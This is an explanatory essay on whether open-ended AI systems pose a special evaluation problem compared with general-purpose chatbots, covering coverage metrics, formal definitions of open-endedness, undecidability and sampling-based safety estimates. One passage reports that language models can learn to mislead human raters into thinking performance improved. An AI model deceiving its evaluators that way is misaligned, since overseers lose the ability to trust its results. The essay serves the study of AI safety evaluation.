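# Whether unassessable novelty is special to open-ended AI or shared by all general-purpose AI

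## What is in dispute, and what makes an output unassessable?

Open-ended AI is a line of research that tries to build computer systems that keep inventing new things, such as programs, game worlds and scientific hypotheses, with no fixed goal that would end the work once reached. It grew out of artificial life, a field that builds lifelike processes in software and takes biological evolution as its model. In recent years researchers have begun to put large language models inside these systems, which has made them more practical to build and has raised a question about safety. Developers normally test an AI system before they release it, but it is not obvious what the tests should contain if the system exists to produce things nobody has seen before. The dispute is over whether only open-ended AI has this difficulty or whether every modern chatbot already has it.

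A company might test a chatbot on forty thousand questions in medicine, law, chemistry and finance before selling it. If a beekeeper then asks whether two mite treatments can go into the same hive, a topic no tester had thought of, the chatbot will still answer, and the answer may be wrong in a way that hurts somebody. The beekeeper's question, rather than anything in the chatbot's design, led it into an untested area.

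A system that evolves programs might keep a store of those it has accepted. At each step it picks one, has a language model rewrite it, runs the result, and measures how far the new program's behaviour lies from the behaviour of those in the store. If the distance is large, the system adds the new program to the store, where it can be picked for later rewriting; otherwise, the system discards it. A program that would have been accepted earlier is rejected once the store holds something similar, so the scoring rule itself pushes the system toward unfamiliar behaviour.

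The chatbot is a *general-purpose model*, meaning a model, such as a large language model, that is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks its makers did not list. The program-evolving system is meant to be an *open-ended system*, one that keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) states this definition mathematically. An *artifact* is anything a system produces that somebody can judge, such as a text, program, design, proof, agent or course of action. The *evaluator* is the person, team or model that judges whether a system is safe (formal definitions use "observer" instead). A *novelty search* rewards candidates for differing from what it has found before, rather than for reaching a goal. Its *archive* is the stored record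 of earlier finds that it compares new candidates with.

A general-purpose model can be part of an open-ended system. Hughes and colleagues describe language models as well suited to varying and selecting candidates in an evolutionary search, and they cite FunSearch, which evolves programs that express new mathematical results, as an early example. FunSearch works within one domain and toward a score, so it is not the pure case sketched above. A program-evolving system like this inherits any surprises its language model could already produce, so the dispute is about what the search adds to them.

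### Three meanings of one word

Evaluators want to make an *advance assessment*, a judgement of safety made before the artifacts exist. The word "unassessable" is used for three situations in which they cannot do this. These situations have little in common, and distinguishing them resolves much of the disagreement.

An output may simply be *unseen*, meaning that nobody has produced that exact string before. This is true of almost any long text. Take a hundred-word note that thanks a neighbour for feeding the cat, and suppose that only three words would fit at each position. The note then has 3 to the power of 100 possible versions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so the one that a chatbot writes is almost certainly new. An evaluator who has read other thank-you notes still knows what this one can and cannot do, so being unseen does not in itself make an output a safety problem.

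The dispute is about *unforeseen* outputs, which are outputs of a kind that nobody had thought to test. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on an adapted version of the language model GPT-3, could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*). Testing it only as a game would have covered fantasy material such as dragons and taverns, but would have given no information about the other GPT-3 capabilities that players reached.

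The remaining case is the *inscrutable* output, whose harm the evaluator cannot judge even after examining it. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that argues for special attention to open-ended AI, cites evidence that language models can learn to mislead their human raters into believing that performance has improved. In such a case, the evaluator foresaw the kind of answer, tested for it and read it, but still misjudged it. Any sufficiently capable system can cause this problem, whether or not it seeks novelty. The problem is also hard to hold against open-ended systems in particular because, as Hughes and colleagues observe, a system whose artifacts have become too complex for people to understand is no longer learnable for them, and so by definition is no longer open-ended for human observers. Inscrutable outputs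 can still be harmful, and an artifact can be learnable in general while hiding one dangerous detail. But better foresight would not solve this problem, so it needs separate remedies.

### Coverage

To compare systems on unforeseen outputs one needs a quantity. *Coverage* is the share of a system's future outputs, weighted by how often they occur, that belongs to kinds the evaluator has already tested. Write K for the set of tested kinds and p(k, t) for the fraction of the system's outputs at time t that fall into kind k. Then

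C(t) = Σ p(k, t), summed over every kind k in K.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the chatbot gives a million replies a day and 97 percent of them fall into tested kinds. Coverage is then 0.97, but 30,000 replies a day are still of kinds that nobody has examined. Coverage measures only the share of replies to which the test evidence applies, so it doesn't show how many replies in either group are harmful.

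Coverage also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts outputs into kinds. If all computer programs count as one kind, the program-evolving system always has a coverage of 1, and the measure is useless. Treating every program as its own kind puts coverage close to zero from the first day, which is the same problem as in the thank-you note example. A useful sorting groups outputs by what matters for harm, such as whether a program opens network connections, deletes files or hides what it does. Any claim that one system has lower coverage than another has to apply the same sorting to both.

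Whether an output can be assessed also depends heavily on the evaluator. A *frozen evaluator* learns nothing more about the system after the date of the test. An *updating evaluator* keeps learning from each new artifact, so K grows over time. The same system can produce outputs far beyond what a frozen evaluator can assess while an updating evaluator can still more or less assess them. The definition of open-endedness covers both cases: an observer who stops learning will always encounter a less predictable artifact later, but a longer history makes any given artifact easier to predict. People who call open-ended systems unpredictable usually mean, without always saying so, that the systems are unpredictable to a frozen evaluator.

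### The two positions

On one view, all general-purpose AI shares the problem. A general-purpose model accepts any input from anybody, so nobody can list in advance what it will be asked, and a harmful ability can go unnoticed until a user's question reveals it. Evaluators already have to vouch for such a model from a small sample. If they have a method that works, it should also work for an open-ended system, since both cases require reliable claims about outputs that nobody can list. If they have no such method, the problem began with the first widely used chatbots, and open-ended systems are just another case of it. Open-ended systems may well produce unforeseen artifacts at a greater rate, but that would make evaluation harder and more expensive, not different in kind.

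The other view is that the problem is special to systems that seek novelty. With a chatbot, unforeseen outputs are a by-product. Most of what people ask next month will resemble what they asked this month, so test results from a sample carry over to the rest. They carry over less well in novelty search, because an evaluator can test only what the system has already produced. Those artifacts are in the archive, and the scoring rule gives no further credit for similar ones, so it pushes the system away from what has been tested. A larger test set would not fix this, because the search would soon move beyond that set too.

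That argument contains two claims, and people who make it tend to shift from one to the other. The first is that rewarding a system for novelty adds unforeseen outputs, so its coverage at any given moment is lower than it would be without that reward. The second is that novelty-seeking makes coverage fall over time, so a fixed set of tests covers less and less of what the system does.

Either can hold without the other. Suppose a program-evolving system has a coverage of 0.80 on the first day and 0.80 a year later. It produces far more untested material than the chatbot, but the untested share stays at one fifth, so an evaluator can measure it once and use it to set limits on the system. A second system might start at 0.99 and fall to 0.40 after a year. It looks safer than the chatbot on the first day, but a certificate issued that day is close to meaningless by the end of the year. The first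 system is consistent with the shared view because it differs from a chatbot only in degree. The second is a real difficulty for that view because the evidence about it goes out of date.

Even so, a fall in coverage would not by itself prove the special view, because a chatbot's coverage can also fall when users discover new uses for it or its maker connects it to new tools. The claim has to be that, under the same sorting, coverage falls faster for the novelty-seeking system because it is rewarded for novelty.

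Self-change may be a second cause. A *self-evolving agent* alters its own weights, memory, tools or workflow while in use, but it need not seek novelty. For example, a customer-service agent might rewrite its own notes to close complaints faster. A novelty search, in turn, need not change the machinery that generates its candidates. The program-evolving system described above can run for a year with the same language model at its core while only the archive grows. Sheth and colleagues rely on both causes. They trace unpredictability to the drive for novelty and the lack of an objective, but they argue that tests of alignment go out of date because the system keeps evolving. The second argument would apply equally to the customer-service agent. If self-change turns out to be the main cause, then the special problem exists, but "open-ended" is the wrong name for it.

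### Who holds which view

Ganguli and colleagues come close to the shared view. They hold that the specific capabilities, inputs and outputs of large generative models cannot be predicted, though they do not discuss systems that search for novelty. On the other side, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) made an early case that open-ended search has safety challenges of its own. Hughes and colleagues place the risks beyond those of existing foundation models (their term for general-purpose models) and call open-ended systems "increasingly unpredictable by design". Kenneth Stanley, who developed novelty search with Joel Lehman, goes further if the LessWrong post *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates a review* reports him correctly. According to the post, he considers open-endedness, not optimization, the root of the risk from superintelligence.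 Sheth and colleagues give the fullest statement of the special view.

The two sides are not equally represented in published work. At least one safety researcher has said outright that open-ended search raises the same safety problems as AI trained by trial and error to earn a reward, and that the two differ only in how hard those problems are. That comes close to the shared view, but it compares open-ended search with reward-trained agents, not general-purpose models. The argument from general-purpose models, as stated here, combines researchers' findings about such models and applies them to a question those researchers were not asking, so it should not be attributed to any of them.

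The position paper by Sheth and colleagues has a section for opposing views, but neither the February 2025 version nor the one that the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted in 2026 takes up the objection that general-purpose models already have the same problem. The 2025 version considers the objections that too much caution would hold the field back, that safety work can wait until the systems are capable of large harm, and that safety mechanisms are futile because open-ended systems are beyond control anyway. The 2026 version replaces these with the views that self-regulation may emerge within such systems, that open-endedness can serve as a tool for robustness, and that there are limits to the safety anyone can enforce.

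The omission matters because the newer version, *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), makes a stronger claim. Its abstract describes the challenges as a distinct class that differs qualitatively from those of "task-bounded or static models". A large language model may be static, but it is not task-bounded. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), a summary from a co-author's institute, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, explains that existing safety methods often assume stable objectives and predictable behaviour. Ganguli and colleagues deny that general-purpose models behave predictably.

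The argument about unpredictability in the 2025 version has the same gap. Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended AI with a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Anyone who knows the reward can roughly predict what such an agent will do, because it will tend toward whatever scores well. That is fair for an agent in a game, but knowing the reward helps much less with a chatbot sold to the public, because strangers choose the questions. The paper counts language-model agents that are not open-ended among its "traditional" systems, but it never shows that the contrast holds for them.

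The 2026 version adds a table comparing ordinary AI safety with open-ended AI safety. Its entries are assertions, not measurements, and several would look different if the ordinary system were a general-purpose model. The row on the shift away from familiar conditions is harder to dismiss. It describes the shift as "typically bounded or task-specific" for ordinary systems, and as unbounded and endogenous (caused by the system itself) for open-ended ones. This is close to the claim that novelty-seeking reduces coverage, and it is the only row that gives a mechanism absent from the example of the chatbot and the beekeeper.

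## Can theory tell an open-ended system from a general-purpose model?

Someone could settle the dispute by finding a formal property that open-ended systems have and general-purpose models lack, and then proving that no evaluator can soundly assess a system with that property in advance. The definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the natural place to start, because Sheth and colleagues base their safety argument on it. Other researchers have tried to prove that certain systems are unpredictable in principle.

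### Two inequalities

In the definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, numbered by time, and an observer uses a statistical model to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. The observer's *loss*, ℓ(t, T), measures how badly the observer predicts the artifact at time T after seeing those up to time t. Because the system's output may be partly random, the definition uses the expected loss, E[ℓ(t, T)], which is the average over that randomness.

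A system shows *novelty* if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any artifact that comes later. Somewhere further on there is another artifact that the frozen observer finds even harder to predict. A system is *learnable* if

for every T, and for all t and t′ with t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

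This means that an observer who has watched for longer beforehand predicts any given artifact better. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if both conditions hold.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a television. A set showing random static is learnable, because the viewer gradually works out how often each shade of grey appears, but after that nothing about the static is new. A set that keeps switching between arbitrary, unrelated channels surprises the viewer each time, but it is not learnable, because the earlier channels give no clue to the next one. Neither television is open-ended, yet an evaluator would find the switching one harder to assess than almost any open-ended system. The definition depends on whether an observer can keep learning from a system's new outputs, not on whether anyone can judge the system's safety in advance.

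The observer also chooses what the loss measures, but must do so before knowing anything about the system. An evaluator could therefore use a loss that ignores how a program is worded and counts only whether it opens network connections or deletes files. A system might be endlessly novel under a loss that counts every character but not novel at all under this one.

### A growing alphabet

A machine that prints one symbol at each step can illustrate the inequalities. At step T it picks from the first T symbols of a long list with equal probability, so the number of possible symbols grows by one each step. An observer who stops learning at step t knows the first t symbols. It divides 99 percent of the probability equally among them and spreads the other 1 percent over a million symbols it has not seen. The loss, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the observer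 gave to the symbol that appeared. The loss is 1 bit for a symbol the observer gave a probability of one half, and about 10 bits for a symbol it gave a probability of one in a thousand.

An observer that stops watching at step 6 gives each known symbol a probability of 0.165, so its loss is 2.6 bits if that symbol appears. It gives each unknown symbol a probability of one in a hundred million, for a loss of 26.6 bits. At step 12, half of the possible symbols are unknown to the observer, so its expected loss is ½ × 2.6 + ½ × 26.6, or 14.6 bits. At step 24, three quarters are unknown and the expected loss is 20.6 bits. If the observer had watched until step 12, its expected loss at step 24 would be only 15.1 bits.

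| Expected loss, in bits | at step 12 | at step 24 | at step 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer frozen at step 6 | 14.6 | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| Observer frozen at step 12 | | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| Observer frozen at step 24 | | | 15.6 |
| Fair die, once learned | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The loss rises along each of the first three rows, which is novelty, and decreases down each column from one alphabet observer to the next, which is learnability. A fair die has no novelty because anyone who has learned that its six faces are equally likely loses the same 2.6 bits on every roll.

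If each symbol counts as its own kind, tests on the first six symbols have a coverage of 6/T, which falls from 0.5 at step 12 to 0.25 at step 24, as the special view predicts. But if the symbols are patterns for equally slippery floor tiles, an evaluator who sorts them by harm puts them all into one kind. Coverage then stays at 1, even though the machine's output is just as novel as before.

The inequality also sets no minimum on how much the loss must rise. For the observer frozen at step 6, the loss reaches 26.4 bits by step 1,000 and can never exceed 26.6, so nearly all of the increase comes in the first 1,000 steps. A system can therefore keep passing the test for novelty for a very long time while becoming imperceptibly harder to predict.

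Hughes and colleagues link their definition to Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that cannot be quantified, though they admit the link is somewhat imprecise. The link fails in the alphabet example. An observer who has worked out the machine's rule but does not know the list of symbols still finds the machine novel and learnable. Yet that observer, though unable to predict which symbol will appear at step T, can give the exact chance that it will be unfamiliar, which is 1 − t/T. An evaluator in that position would know how fast its knowledge goes out of date, and could issue a certificate with a sensible expiry date.

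### Which systems qualify

Hughes and colleagues' three main examples all come from machine learning. One is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Its artifacts here are the successive policies (rules for choosing moves) that training produces. Expert players find the policies' moves unlikely and lose to them. They improve by studying the moves, but further training produces policies that beat even players who have done so.

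The agent AdA trains in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, and the observer tries to predict which abilities it will show next. POET trains a population of agents, each paired with an environment that mutates during training. The mutations produce surprising environments, but each mutation is small, so an environment's ancestry is a good guide to its present features.

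None of these systems is open-ended for every observer or indefinitely. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would never find AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, novel, and an average club player would eventually be unable to learn from it. Hughes and colleagues call AdA finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about a month, because its novelty starts to level off after that much training. They expect POET's novelty to level off too once its agents can cross every terrain its settings allow.

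Under this definition, a system can be open-ended without seeking novelty or lacking an objective. POET does seek variety among its environments, but AlphaGo trains toward the fixed goal of winning at Go. AlphaGo still qualifies because its policies change in ways that experts can't foresee but can learn from. A theorem about all open-ended systems would therefore also apply to AlphaGo, so it could not show that a reward for novelty causes any particular effect.

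### Where general-purpose models fall

Hughes and colleagues class today's foundation models as not open-ended "with respect to any observer who can model their training dataset". They reason that developers train such a model on a fixed body of data, and that the patterns in that data must be learnable because the model learned them. An observer who also learns them will eventually be surprised only by random variation.

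The argument depends on the condition in the quoted phrase. No human evaluator can model a large part of the internet, so the argument establishes nothing for the people who judge whether a chatbot is safe. Another language model might meet the condition, but then the chatbot would be predictable to that model, not to the safety team.

The paper makes three further concessions. The first is that a foundation model may appear open-ended to people if the subject is broad enough, because human memory is limited. It compares this to reading Wikipedia in order of increasing difficulty. Every so often an article is more surprising than any before it, and earlier articles help with later ones, until the reader starts to forget. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, and at that point learnability fails. The second concession is that a model's replies depend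 on its context, the text it is given, and that this "breaks the logic" of the argument. A context could in principle steer a model to recombine ideas without end, if something outside the model checked which results were valid. The third is that developers retrain their models on new data, some of it from the models' own conversations with people, so the data are not really fixed.

A better argument for the same conclusion does not need an observer who can model the internet. Suppose a chatbot's weights never change, its users' questions come from a stable mix, and each conversation starts afresh. Every reply is then a draw from the same distribution, so an observer who stops learning at any moment has the same expected loss on the thousandth reply as on the millionth. That loss may be enormous if the observer knows little, but it does not rise, and the novelty inequality requires a rise.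 Under these conditions, a chatbot is not open-ended for any observer, expert or beginner. It is like a die with a billion faces, of which the evaluator has seen a few thousand. Unfamiliar faces turn up all the time, but at a steady rate, which the statistics of testing rely on.

Each concession removes one of these conditions. A long conversation changes the context, retraining changes the weights, and users find new things to ask. Once the conditions no longer hold, a sequence of chatbot replies can also satisfy the novelty inequality, although people would then supply much of the novelty.

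The comparison between AlphaGo and foundation models is also uneven. AlphaGo's artifacts are policies from different stages of training, while the foundation model is a finished product with fixed weights. If AlphaGo is frozen at the end of training and plays a million games against a stable set of opponents, its games come from a fixed distribution and it fails the test just as the chatbot does. Conversely, the artifacts could be the successive models that a company releases. Hughes and colleagues use a research laboratory as an informal example of an open-ended system, with its papers as the artifacts and a student at another laboratory as the observer. A laboratory that publishes ever more capable language models fits that description about as well.

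So the definition distinguishes processes that keep changing from processes that stay the same. The program-evolving system from the first example counts as changing even though its language model is fixed, because its growing archive alters what it will accept next. A general-purpose model with fixed weights and a stable stream of questions does not count as changing, though it may if it has a long-term memory or is regularly retrained.

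### From surprise to danger

In their 2026 paper *Position*, Sheth and colleagues adopt this definition with small changes of notation and try to derive their safety claims from it. The argument has three gaps.

Sheth and colleagues base their claim about unpredictability on an inference from loss to probability. With the usual loss functions, a higher loss on a particular artifact means that the observer gave it a lower probability. Novelty guarantees that some later artifact has a higher expected loss for a frozen observer, and they conclude that the observer also gives that artifact a lower expected probability. That does not follow, because after averaging, the artifact with the higher expected loss can also have the higher expected probability.

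Suppose the observer always gives Monday's artifact a probability of 0.4. Friday's artifact depends on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the system produces an artifact the observer gave a probability of 0.9, and if it lands tails, one the observer gave 0.01. Monday's expected loss is 1.3 bits. Friday's loss is 0.15 bits after heads and 6.6 bits after tails, or 3.4 bits on average, so Friday's artifact is harder to predict by the definition. But the average probability for Friday is (0.9 + 0.01) / 2, or 0.455, which is higher than Monday's 0.4. The two measures disagree because very low probabilities raise the average logarithmic loss much more than they lower the average probability.

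Stating the claim in terms of loss instead of probability easily closes this gap. Loss is arguably the better measure for safety, since evaluators worry about rare shocks. But the corrected claim only restates the novelty condition. It concerns how hard the artifact is to guess, and the thank-you note to a neighbour was also almost impossible to guess word for word. Under the formula, an artifact is unpredictable because it has not been seen before, whereas the dispute is about artifacts of a kind nobody foresaw.

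Harm enters at the next step. Sheth and colleagues write h(A) for the harm that an artifact A does and M_t for the state of the observer's knowledge at time t. The estimated risk is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

that is, the harm the observer expects from A, given what the observer knows at time t. An artifact is acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than some threshold ε. Certification fails, in their account, if there are times t < t′ < t* such that

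R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

The formula is meant to capture cases where an artifact looks safe now but later ones turn out to be too dangerous. But both risk estimates have the same subscript t, so they come from the same observer at the same moment. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, and in January an evaluator estimates the risk of February's artifact at 0.004 and that of June's at 0.03. The formula counts this as a failed certification, even though the evaluator has foreseen the danger in June five months ahead and can refuse to certify anything after May. The paper's formula for alignment failures has the same structure and the same flaw.

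A certificate is actually wrong when the evaluator's estimate for June's artifact is acceptable, R_t(A_t*) ≤ ε, but the artifact's true expected harm, E[h(A_t*)], is above ε. This condition describes the problem well, but it also covers a chatbot whose testers in January underestimated how much harm its medical advice would do in June. The condition does not involve novelty, so tying it to open-ended systems would require showing that such errors are more common or larger in those systems.

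The definition does not link novelty to danger, because it does not include harm. If h is set to zero for every symbol in the growing alphabet, the machine is still novel and learnable, but its risk is zero at every step. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of alignment cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone, since one also needs some notion of what it means for an artifact to agree with human values. They are right, and the same applies to their formula for harm. To conclude that new artifacts are more dangerous, one needs a premise about the world, for instance that the share of harmful kinds is higher in unexplored territory than in territory the evaluator knows. Mathematics alone cannot establish that premise, which may be true of dangerous chemistry and false of floor tiles.

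AlphaGo is also a counterexample to their contrast between open-ended AI and agents that learn from a fixed reward, because it is both under the definition they adopt. A lack of objectives may well make a system harder to predict, but that lack is an extra assumption about some open-ended systems.

Finally, Sheth and colleagues place many current systems, such as language models with memory, on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, and they expect several of the risks to appear in weaker form in these systems. This view is sensible, but it weakens their claim of a qualitative difference, because a risk that grows gradually along a continuum differs only in degree unless something changes abruptly at some point. The inequalities either hold or fail for a given observer, but they do not show where that point would be.

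### Undecidability

A different kind of argument comes from the theory of computation. A question is *undecidable* if no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. In the classic example, the halting problem, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If open-ended systems necessarily raise undecidable questions, no evaluator could answer all of them.

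*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) proves a result of this type for systems that follow a fixed, fully known rule from a fully known starting state. Its definition of *strong open-ended evolution* requires that for every moment there is a later one at which the system's state is more complex, and that complexity never falls back by much. The paper rejects the first condition alone as too weak, because a program that lists all strings of symbols in order would meet it. It measures complexity in ways that give low values to both random and very regular strings, so that noise does not count as an increase in complexity.

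The theorem also relies on a definition of adaptation. A system is adapted to its environment at a given time if a short program can reconstruct the relevant facts about the environment from the system's state. For example, an organism that must find food on a grid is adapted if its genetic code, read by fixed rules, yields the food's coordinates. According to the theorem, if a system is adapted at infinitely many times and shows strong open-ended evolution, no program can list the times at which it is adapted. It follows that any algorithm can identify only a limited number of these times.

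The proof assumes that a program can list the times, then derives a contradiction. Any time on the list could be described by giving this program, whose length is fixed, and the time's position in the list. The complexity measures count only the structured part of a description and ignore the patternless remainder. Infinitely many positions are numbers with no pattern, so for those times all the structure is in the program, and their complexity stays low or grows extremely slowly. Another theorem ties the descriptive complexity of a state to that of the time at which the system reaches it. The system's complexity would therefore keep dropping back to a low level, which strong open-ended evolution rules out.

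This is a real impossibility result, but it has little bearing on whether someone can test an AI system. The theorem concerns a list of all adapted times, and the state at any particular time can still be computed by running the system up to that time. An evaluator who wants to know what such a system does in its first billion steps can in principle run a copy in isolation and observe it.

The theorem also assumes infinitely many possible states. A real computer has finite memory, so if it follows a fixed rule without outside input, it must eventually repeat a state. AdA and POET, which Hughes and colleagues expect to stop producing novelty eventually, do not grow in complexity for ever and so fall outside the theorem. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues present only one example of strong open-ended evolution, a system adapted from work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It searches for programs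 that run as long as possible before stopping. Computing its next state would require solving the halting problem, as they acknowledge, so no computer can run it.

Even for systems within its scope, the theorem shows that strong open-ended evolution requires undecidability, but not that undecidability occurs only in such systems. General-purpose models raise undecidable questions too.

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) demonstrated this with an existing model. A deterministic language model that reads inputs of limited length, say 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), is equivalent to a machine with a finite number of states, so it cannot carry out every computation. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights, to an external memory, a simple store of named values. In each cycle, a few lines of ordinary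 code fetch a prompt from the memory, pass it to the model, pick out the instructions in the model's reply, and update the memory. He wrote prompts that make this arrangement imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program if it has enough storage. The machine he chose has 15 internal states and two symbols, which left 29 cases to check, and the model replied correctly in all of them.

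Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the external memory in a follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They ran Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 in a loop that adds each output to the end of a growing text, which serves as the memory, while the model's reading window moves along from the beginning. With a single prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a system that can imitate any Turing machine.

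Since these arrangements can run any program, the halting problem applies to them. No procedure can determine, for every starting text, whether the model will ever stop or ever write a given sentence. Like the theorem on evolution, both results require unlimited storage, so they hold only in principle. But if undecidability in principle is the test, it cannot distinguish a general-purpose model with memory from a system that shows strong open-ended evolution, because both are undecidable in that sense.

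The undecidability in these proofs also has little to do with an evaluator's everyday worries. In the 29 cases, the language model is about as predictable as a language model can be, because Schuurmans checked every reply it would need to give. He reports that the behaviour was brittle, that not every model he tried succeeded, and that he could not get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". But once he had found prompts that worked, each step was certain, and only the long-run course of an arbitrary program remained undecidable. By contrast, the beekeeper's chatbot certainly stops after a few paragraphs, but nobody had checked whether the advice in that single reply is right.

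### Systems smarter than their evaluators

Yampolskiy (2019) offers another proof in *Unpredictability of AI*. He argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

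For example, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make each turn. If they could have predicted every move by thought alone, they could have played as well as it did.

The argument is persuasive when people predict by thought alone, but weaker when they can use tools. If a system is deterministic, a person with a copy of it can learn its next decision by running the copy on the same input, without becoming any smarter. The prediction then comes from the copy, but an evaluator needs the answer before the decision takes effect in the world, and testing in isolation often provides it.

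The proof also leaves a great deal predictable, as Yampolskiy says. It does not rule out statistical predictions that do better than chance. Outcomes can also be easier to foresee than the steps that lead to them. For example, Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple computer simulations whose details nobody can predict without running them, but whose large-scale behaviour follows simpler rules. Safety assessments are usually about this kind of large-scale behaviour. An evaluator often needs to know whether a chatbot will give instructions for making a poison, but rarely needs to predict its exact wording.

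Yampolskiy's proof depends on how intelligent a system is and makes no use of novelty. It applies to a superhuman chatbot with fixed weights, but not to an open-ended system that evolves programs and is less intelligent than its makers. Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. By that rule, a very capable general-purpose model would surprise people more than a modest novelty search would, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unassessable novelty were special to open-ended AI.

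Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, that comes closer to that view. It describes an AI that is less competent than people overall but still unpredictable to them, because it searches a part of the space of possibilities that people find hard to handle. A novelty search might end up in such a part of the space, but this is a conjecture, and neither Arbital nor Yampolskiy offers a proof.

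### Worst cases and real systems

Undecidability theorems concern the worst case. Yampolskiy cites the best-known general one, Rice's theorem, which states that no method can decide for every program whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. It is still possible to establish that a particular program is safe, and programmers routinely do this for short programs whose every path they can trace. The theorem guarantees only that any method will fail on some programs, which may or may not be ones anybody would want to run.

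Being undecidable is also different from being hard to foresee, and either can occur without the other. A program could go through the even numbers from 4 upward, printing a dot for each one that is the sum of two prime numbers and sounding an alarm at the first that is not. Nobody knows whether the alarm will ever sound, because knowing would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since the eighteenth century. Yet anyone can foresee that the program will print more dots tomorrow. Another program could shuffle a pack of cards using electrical noise, print the order and stop. It is certain to stop, but nobody can foresee the order it will print.

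Real assessments have a time limit, a finite machine and a tolerance for rare failures. Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether to approve the chatbot and the program-evolving system for one year, and wants to know how often each will produce code that deletes files without asking. The answer might be one output in ten million for the chatbot and one in a thousand for the program-evolving system, or the reverse. Both answers are consistent with every theorem described here, because the theorems contain no rates. They concern what a system might do given unlimited time and storage, or what a person could predict in perfect detail. The inequalities of Hughes and colleagues come closer because they compare an observer's errors at different times, but they yield a rate only after someone has specified the observer, the kinds of harm and the sequence of artifacts, and taken measurements.

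## How can evaluators vouch for outputs they cannot list?

Evaluators of general-purpose models already vouch for outputs that nobody has foreseen. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a field of research on forecasting how AI systems will perform, gives the example of a request for a marketing speech. The people who request it want something original, even surprising, so they don't need to predict its wording. They need to know beforehand whether the speech will follow their outline, avoid offensive content and persuade the audience to buy. The paper argues that it is no longer feasible to verify that a general-purpose AI system works correctly in every case, and that evaluators should instead predict indicators such as safety and performance.

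Evaluators can support such a prediction in three ways. They can test a sample of outputs and infer how often the rest will fail. They can show that the system cannot do a certain kind of harm. They can check each output as it appears and block the bad ones. None of these methods requires a list of future outputs, but each depends on an assumption that may not hold.

### What a clean sample proves

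Suppose testers randomly sample 3,000 of the questions people ask a chatbot and find that none gets a harmful reply. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.1 percent, the chance of 3,000 harmless replies in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent. By the *rule of three*, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n.

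The testers only have to recognise a harmful reply when they read one, even if they had not imagined that failure in advance. If one question in 500 concerned a topic that no tester had thought of, and the chatbot always answered it dangerously, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about six such questions. The chance that the sample contained none would be about 0.25%.

However, the bound is weak at the scale at which people use these systems. A failure rate of 0.1 percent still allows 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The testers would need 30 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses.

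A second calculation, the *Good–Turing estimate*, estimates the chance that the next output will be of a kind the testers have not seen. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 1,000 tests produce 20 kinds that occur only once, the chance is about 20/1,000, or 2 percent.

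This works because the next output is in nearly the same position as any one of the 1,000 outputs compared with the other 999. Twenty of the 1,000 were the only output of their kind, so each of those 20 would have surprised somebody who had seen all the others.

The estimate lets an evaluator measure coverage from the tests alone. In this example coverage is about 98 percent, and the evaluator can report that without describing any of the missing kinds. The figure depends on how finely the evaluator sorts outputs, and it does not show how harmful the unseen kinds are.

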